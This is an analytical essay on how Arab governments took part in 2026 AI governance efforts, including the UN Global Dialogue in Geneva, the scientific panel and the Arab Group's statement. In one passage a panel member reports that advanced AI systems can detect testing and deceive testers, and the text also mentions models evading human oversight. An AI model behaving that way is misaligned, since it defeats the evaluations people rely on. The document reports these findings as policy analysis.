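The alliance's supporters can answer that a university should not have to defend the police. Middle East AI News' *Qatar launches Global Alliance for AI Ethics at UN* says the alliance is well placed to encourage wide dialogue because a university sponsors it, not a ministry. But the university has close ties to the state. It belongs to the Qatar Foundation, which the emir's mother chairs, and Al Mannai announced the alliance in a speech on the emir's behalf. The observatory could show its independence by auditing a Qatari government system early on and publishing the result.

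Qatar has also begun to write more specific rules. Working with Britain, Qatar University and several UN institutions, it launched a charter on AI in humanitarian work on 5 December 2026. Qatar Day's *Qatar Launches Ethical Charter for AI Use in Humanitarian Work* (2026) reports that a person must review every high-risk decision, that agencies may use data about aid recipients only for the humanitarian purpose for which they collected it, and that recipients should be able to challenge the outcome. If software removed a refugee family from a cash aid list, the family could ask for the reason and contest it. The charter covers only aid operations, so it would not give the same right to a migrant worker whom a police camera in Doha mistook for a suspect.

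## Arab governments at the United Nations and the AI summits

Qatar announced its ethics alliance at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the United Nations held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Any UN member could attend, whereas the hosts of earlier AI summits had chosen which countries to invite. The event's official page, *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, records delegations from 163 countries. CADE, a civil society project, puts attendance at more than 3,000, including over 60 ministers, in its notice *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The National's lower figure of 104 countries and organisations was a forecast from the opening day.

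The General Assembly created the dialogue in August 2025, along with a scientific panel to inform it. The Assembly adopted that resolution without a vote, but the United States voted against the panel's membership six months later.

### What the dialogue and the panel can do

The dialogue is an annual conference. Ministers give short speeches, and companies, researchers and campaigners join the discussions. The two ambassadors who chair it write a summary. Governments do not negotiate the summary line by line, so it does not bind them.

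The panel's 40 experts were chosen from more than 2,600 candidates and serve in a personal capacity until February 2029, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize, co-chair it. In the United Nations' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing*, an automatic transcript from 19 June, Bengio said that the members had split into seven working groups and read one another's drafts. They had less than five months to write a preliminary report. Ressa said that governments should treat the findings as "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", because 40 scientists who must agree end up with moderate conclusions.

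The panel makes no policy recommendations, and Bengio told the delegations in Geneva that making them was their job. Neither the panel nor the dialogue can enter a laboratory, demand a company's test results or hold back a model's release. If the panel learned in July 2026 that a new model could break into hospital networks, it could publish a short brief within weeks. But the dialogue would not meet again until 3 May 2027, and ministers could only discuss the model there.

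At least two panel members come from Arab states. Mennatallah El-Assady, an Egyptian computer scientist, presented the findings on AI's technical progress. She said that safety checks still relied on developers' goodwill, and that advanced systems could detect when they were being tested and deceive the testers. Tuka Alhanai, from the UAE, worked in the group on science, health, education and agriculture. Both contribute expertise to the report but do not represent any government, so their membership does not give Egypt or the UAE a say in it.

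### Nine speeches in Geneva

Nine of the Arab League's 22 members spoke in the two government sessions. Most speakers had three minutes before the microphone was cut off. *Setting the Scene*, the United Nations' automatic transcript of the opening day, gets some names wrong, and the English text of several Arabic speeches comes from an interpreter.

Omar Al Olama said that people become known as tyrants or merciful rulers through their decisions, and that AI agents now make decisions too. He proposed borrowing three protections against tyranny from constitutional government: separation of powers, decentralisation and an independent judiciary.

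Al Olama used the terms "separation of powers", "decentralisation" and "independent judiciary" loosely. Separation of powers normally means that one branch of government can stop another, but he meant that many people, not just a few, should have access to AI. A billion people can use a company's chatbot without having any power over the company. He used decentralisation to mean spreading infrastructure, and cited Emirati investment in Africa and South America. If an Emirati company builds a data centre in Kenya, Kenyans may get faster and cheaper computing, but the owner still decides who can rent it. He wanted the United Nations to act as the independent judiciary and a custodian of AI's future, but the UN dialogue lacks a court's power to order someone to stop. The UAE would find it awkward to apply the same three tests to the AI agents now entering its own ministries, because its parliament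 is only advisory.

Saudi Arabia's communications minister, Abdullah Alswaha, complained that two countries hold 90 per cent of the world's compute and AI intellectual property. Figures from the next day's safety session support his claim about compute. In the United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3*, Costa Rica's technology minister, Paula Bogantes Zamora, said that the United States had about 75 per cent of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters and China had 15 per cent. She also said that the two countries had produced 94 of 2025's 107 notable models.

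Alswaha said the kingdom would reach 6 gigawatts of capacity within a few years, while the world would need more than 80. The kingdom, with about 0.4 per cent of the world's people, would then have up to 7.5 per cent of that total. This would reduce the dominance of the two leading countries, but it would help poorer states only if the kingdom let them use some of the capacity on terms they could afford. He also urged the meeting to declare AI an "existential necessity", meaning that people could not do without it. Most speakers on AI safety use "existential" for the danger that AI could destroy humanity.

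Qatar's minister set out three priorities. The first was wider access to computing power, data, skills and open-source models, including models in Arabic. The second was safe models and compatible rules between countries, because the dangers of insecure models "do not know borders". This priority rests on the argument Al Olama had made in 2023 that countries share the same fate. The third was respect for human rights and international law.

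Libya sent the president of its Presidential Council, Mohamed Menfi, who spoke more as an African leader than an Arab one. Africa has 1.4 billion people, about a sixth of humanity, but fewer than 2 per cent of the world's data centres. Menfi compared data to minerals, saying that Africans would not let others exploit their data without benefit to Africans, just as they would not give up their natural resources. The comparison is imperfect because copying data, unlike exporting oil, leaves the original in place. But a government can still lose the chance to charge for a copied medical record or to control how a foreign company uses it.

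Somalia's communications minister made the clearest case for global rules. In the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*, the transcript of the second day, he said that the UN's telecommunications agency, the ITU, had recognised Somalia as the world's best performer in reforming telecoms regulation. He said AI was a different challenge that no country, or even regional bloc, could govern alone. A telecoms regulator can license masts and cables inside the country, but people in Mogadishu use chatbots that run on servers abroad. His government also lacks affordable computing, reliable electricity, good data and skilled staff, so even a perfect law would be of little use to it.

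Algeria's telecoms minister said principles were not enough without mechanisms and measurable progress, and called for a global agreement. Iraq's minister wanted AI kept out of lethal weapons, a demand outside the scope of the dialogue, which covers only civilian AI. Lebanon's minister described a national training programme and asked for standards that countries could put into practice.

Bahrain went furthest towards a binding text. Its minister said the kingdom was working with the Digital Cooperation Organization, an intergovernmental body based in Riyadh, on "exploratory work for initiating a study" for a global AI treaty initiative. That work is several stages short of a treaty. The minister also promised respect for national policy priorities, which may mean that each country could opt out of the parts it disliked. But a Gulf state with no frontier AI developer could be a useful sponsor,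 because neither the United States nor China would have to regard its draft as the other's project.

Egypt, Jordan and Morocco did not speak in either government session. This may not reflect a lack of interest, because the chairs ran out of time with delegations still waiting. Egypt had taken part in France's G7 talks on AI that summer, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, and France's minister named Morocco among the supporters of an initiative to protect children from AI.

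### The Arab Group's common position

Abdulaziz Alwasil, the Saudi ambassador to the UN, had delivered a joint statement for the Arab states at the General Assembly's briefing on 19 June, two and a half weeks before Geneva. Riyadh Daily's *Saudi Arabia, on Behalf of the Arab Group, Stresses Shared International Responsibility* reports that he wanted member states to have a central role in any future arrangement for governing AI, and each country to keep its sovereign right to write its own policy according to its development needs. He also said ethical frameworks should protect privacy and human rights, and take account of each society's culture and values.

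A central role for states has attractions for a small country. Jordan can vote in the General Assembly but has no say on the board of a company such as OpenAI. If companies and professional bodies write the rules among themselves, a Jordanian ministry may learn of them only when it buys an AI product. The group also welcomed dialogue with companies, universities and civil society, so it did not ask for governments to act alone.

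But ministries can also cause the harm. A migrant worker misidentified by a police camera will get little help from a body in which the government that runs the police has the most influence. The appeal to societal values could justify testing a chatbot's advice on mourning or marriage with local families, which would be sensible, but it could also justify blocking a chatbot that explains how to report domestic violence. The statement left each government to decide which of these its values required.

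The group named three risks, all forms of misuse: misinformation, deepfakes and cyberattacks. It did not mention accidents, government surveillance or loss of control. UN Geneva's *AI Governance* quotes the panel's broader warning that AI could "cause catastrophic harm, either on its own or due to malicious users".

The panel had not yet published its report when Alwasil spoke, and 22 governments can usually agree only on what the most reluctant of them will accept. The omission is still surprising, because Saudi Arabia and the UAE had already signed stronger language in the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, which warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm", deliberate or unintentional, from the most capable models.

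According to Okaz, which gives a fuller account, the group asked richer countries for training, research support and the transfer of knowledge and technology, as well as help for young people, women and entrepreneurs. These requests would require more of the leading AI states than the ethical principles, which would require almost nothing of them.

The UAE endorsed the group's statement, and the UAE Mission to the UN (2026) then asked whether the panel's report would cover people with disabilities, the use of AI in humanitarian work, and water recycling in data centres. Water is a practical concern for the UAE, a desert country planning 5 gigawatts of data centres. The mission also listed the rights of women, children and disabled people among its priorities for Geneva, but Al Olama's speech there did not mention them.

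### Capacity first or safety first

More than 1,500 written submissions came in before the dialogue. IT-Online reports that governments were the only group to put capacity building first, while most other groups put safety first. Capacity building means helping countries acquire the people, institutions and computing they need to use and govern AI.

Arab governments' views were thus typical of their own group, the G77, a bloc of 134 developing countries. The G77 told the meeting in Geneva that AI was "first and foremost a development issue". Indonesia's minister put the idea more bluntly as "capacity before compliance".

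The two priorities, capacity and safety, overlap more than the ranking suggests. Ressa gave an example from Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, in which machine translation turned "antibiotics" into "insecticides" in a statement about what a patient had received intravenously. Preventing such an error takes Tigrinya speakers who can test the software (capacity) and a rule that requires someone to fix it (safety). Ressa also told ministers that most of their countries could not yet test or audit AI systems. Until they can, a safety rule would have little effect there.

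A government can still build AI capacity in ways that make nobody safer. Suppose an Arab state receives a grant of $10 million. It could buy about 330 advanced chips at $30,000 each, not counting the cost of a building or electricity. The chips would attract more publicity than hiring staff, but they would be far too few to train a frontier model. For the same money, the state could employ 20 specialists at $100,000 a year for five years to test the models its hospitals and ministries already use. Twenty good testers would be a large team by the region's standards.

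Senegal's minister told the dialogue that Saudi Arabia and Kenya had launched a global capacity-building network of training and research centres in 2025. UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that more than 20 states had nominated centres. Saudi Arabia was the only Arab state on the list the minister read out, so the network has done little yet for the poorer Arab countries.

### From Bletchley Park to New Delhi

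Before the dialogue, governments had discussed AI at a series of summits that began at Bletchley Park in Britain. Saudi Arabia and the UAE were the only Arab states among the 28 countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration. Both also joined the ministerial statement in Seoul in May 2024, which covered thresholds for severe risks and the danger that a model might evade human oversight.

The later summits had broader aims. The UAE and Morocco were among the signatories of the Paris statement of February 2025, which was mainly about inclusive and sustainable AI. Saudi Arabia backed the New Delhi declaration of February 2026, according to GCC Business News' *Saudi Arabia supports New Delhi AI Declaration; Drives Vision 2030*. The declaration has seven themes, including access to AI resources, economic growth, science and trusted AI. It stresses respect for national sovereignty and commits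 participants to promoting voluntary, non-binding frameworks.

Saudi Arabia could sign the declarations at both Bletchley and New Delhi because neither required it to do anything specific. The signatures therefore show which countries wanted to take part in the summits, but they show very little about what those countries would accept in a treaty.

Saudi Arabia helped to draft the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, according to Riyadh Daily's *Saudi Arabia Participates in Drafting the International AI Safety Report 2026*. The report grew out of the Bletchley summit, and its chair, Bengio, also co-chairs the UN panel. The kingdom also became the first Arab member of the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), a group of governments that works with the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich economies. In Zawya's *Saudi Arabia becomes first Arab nation to join global AI partnership*, the head of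 SDAIA said that membership would extend the monitoring of AI risks to the Middle East. In Asharq Al-Awsat's *Saudi Arabia Participates in GPAI Paris Meeting for First Time as Member*, an SDAIA official asked for practical tools that allow for different national priorities. The Arab Group made a similar request in New York the same month.

Gulf states have also chaired and hosted international meetings on AI. Majed Al Mesmar, the head of the UAE's telecoms regulator, co-chaired an ITU meeting on AI governance in Geneva in July 2025. He and the French envoy signed its summary, Al Mesmar and Bouverot (2025), *2025 AI Governance Dialogue Co-Chairs Statement*. Saudi Arabia hosted UNESCO's forum on AI ethics in Riyadh in September 2026, after Thailand hosted it in 2025. A host can shape the programme and choose some of the speakers, but UNESCO had already adopted its ethical standard in 2021.

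### Requests and results

The two ambassadors who chaired the Geneva dialogue identified four areas of emerging agreement, set out in the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. The table compares these areas with what Arab delegations had asked for in New York and Geneva.

| Request | Who made it | The four areas of agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity building and access to technology | Arab Group, Qatar, Somalia | Calls both essential, along with sustained investment |
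| Compatible rules between countries | Qatar, Bahrain | Supports "inclusive and interoperable approaches" |
| Human rights | Arab Group, Qatar | Included at every stage of an AI system's life |
| Protection of children | Iraq | Included, with particular emphasis |
| Respect for cultural values | Arab Group | Recognises that AI has cultural and linguistic effects |
| A central role for states | Arab Group | Says no government, company or institution can govern AI alone |
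| A sovereign right to set national policy | Arab Group | No mention |
| A global agreement or treaty | Algeria, Bahrain | No mention |

The text matches requests by Arab states, but this does not prove that they influenced it. The G77 asked for capacity building on behalf of 134 countries, and dozens of ministers repeated the request, so the chairs would almost certainly have written the same paragraph about it if no Arab delegation had come to Geneva. Iraq cannot take much credit for the inclusion of child protection, because Guterres made it a centrepiece of his opening speech.

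Requests that few others made would be better evidence of influence, and those fared worse. The chairs answered the call for a central role for states with a sentence about working with other groups, and they left out the treaty. Other countries shared even the Arab Group's insistence on sovereignty. In Geneva, Zambia spoke for a group of countries that wanted every state to choose its own path and safeguard its technological sovereignty. The New Delhi declaration had stressed national sovereignty four months before Alwasil's speech, so the speech cannot have been the source of that wording.

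Arab influence is easier to find in institutions than in the wording of texts. Al Olama and the Saudi computer scientist Latifa Al-Abdulkarim sat on the 39-member body that advised Guterres on AI in 2023 and 2024. The Saudi Ministry of Communications and Information Technology also lists Al-Abdulkarim in the kingdom's delegation. In 2024 the body recommended a scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue, a capacity network and a global fund. The first three now exist, and Guterres told the Geneva meeting that he would soon send the General Assembly his recommendations on the fund. Two of 39 members cannot claim authorship of this design, but they were present when the body settled on it. The ITU hoped for a similar effect from the summary that Al Mesmar co-signed. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (ITU, 2025) suggested that the "Ten Pillars" could be a valuable input for the UN dialogue.

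All of these people came from the Gulf. Staffing a delegation, a network or a drafting group for several years takes money, which Somalia does not have. As a member of the Arab Group, Somalia can add its name to a common statement, but the Saudi ambassador delivers it.

The Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* found that the discussions largely left out the use of AI in international warfare and domestic surveillance. The initiative brings together technology companies, human rights groups, investors and academics, and wants a larger role for civil society in such meetings. Its criticism fits the Arab contributions well. Although Iraq raised weapons, none of the nine speakers mentioned surveillance by their own governments.

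### Sovereignty and common safety rules

In Geneva, Lebanon's minister defined sovereignty "not as isolation, but as capability and choice." A country is sovereign in this sense if it understands the technology it adopts and is able to refuse it. This kind of sovereignty supports common safety rules, because a state that can test a model can check whether the developer has kept its promises.

Sovereignty can also make it easier for states to join an agreement. The UAE and Saudi Arabia would be more likely to accept a shared limit on dangerous models if they kept control over how their courts treat a chatbot's advice on divorce. Countries can differ on such rules without endangering one another, just as people in Brazil are no less safe if Tunisia and Saudi Arabia regulate a marriage chatbot differently.

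Frontier models differ because harm from them may spread beyond the country that set the rules. In the example of ten countries with one developer each, a common rule that halves every developer's risk cuts the yearly chance of a disaster from 9.6 to 4.9 per cent. If two countries use their sovereign right to stay out, the chance rises only to 5.8 per cent. But if four of the other eight developers then move to those two countries to escape the rule, it reaches 7.7 per cent, and about three-fifths of the rule's benefit is lost.

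Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, warned the safety session about such moves, which lawyers call regulatory arbitrage. The UAE and Saudi Arabia can offer frontier developers electricity, capital and data centres, so an exemption from safety agreements would be far more tempting there than in Somalia, which could stay outside every agreement without attracting a single developer. American chip controls would limit which developers could move to the Gulf, but would not set safety requirements for their models.

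The United States is a bigger obstacle to common rules than the Arab Group. Its representative in Geneva said that voluntary cooperation between government and industry was the only approach to AI security agile enough to work. Most frontier developers are in the United States, so as long as it holds that view, an Arab promise to accept binding limits would change little. But such a promise would make it harder for Washington to argue that global rules are pointless because other countries would undercut them.

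Bogantes Zamora took a middle position, saying that countries did not need identical laws but that respect for national context "must not become an excuse" for ignoring one another's evidence and safeguards. She proposed a minimum level of compatibility before the 2027 dialogue, with shared terms, comparable risk levels, consistent documentation and a common way to report incidents. Each state could phase these in as its institutions grew.

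Even this modest plan takes detailed work. Syed Ahmed of Infosys, an Indian technology company, told the session that his firm had tried to use AI to match different countries' rules and found it hard. He said that "transparency" in one international standard means that a company can explain its model, while under the EU's law it means keeping logs and other evidence. A company could meet one requirement and fail the other. But Yoichi Iida, an adviser to Japan's government, said his colleagues had compared the G7's code for advanced AI with the framework of ASEAN, the bloc of South-East Asian states, and found many more similarities than gaps.

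The Arab states could start by sharing incident reports. Suppose a hospital in Cairo withdraws a symptom chatbot after it tells several heart attack patients to stay at home. Egypt files the case as a medical complaint, and a hospital in Riyadh that uses the same model never hears of it. If Egypt instead recorded the model, version, dialect and harm on a shared form, the Saudi regulator could warn its own hospitals the next morning and still decide for itself whether to switch the chatbot off.
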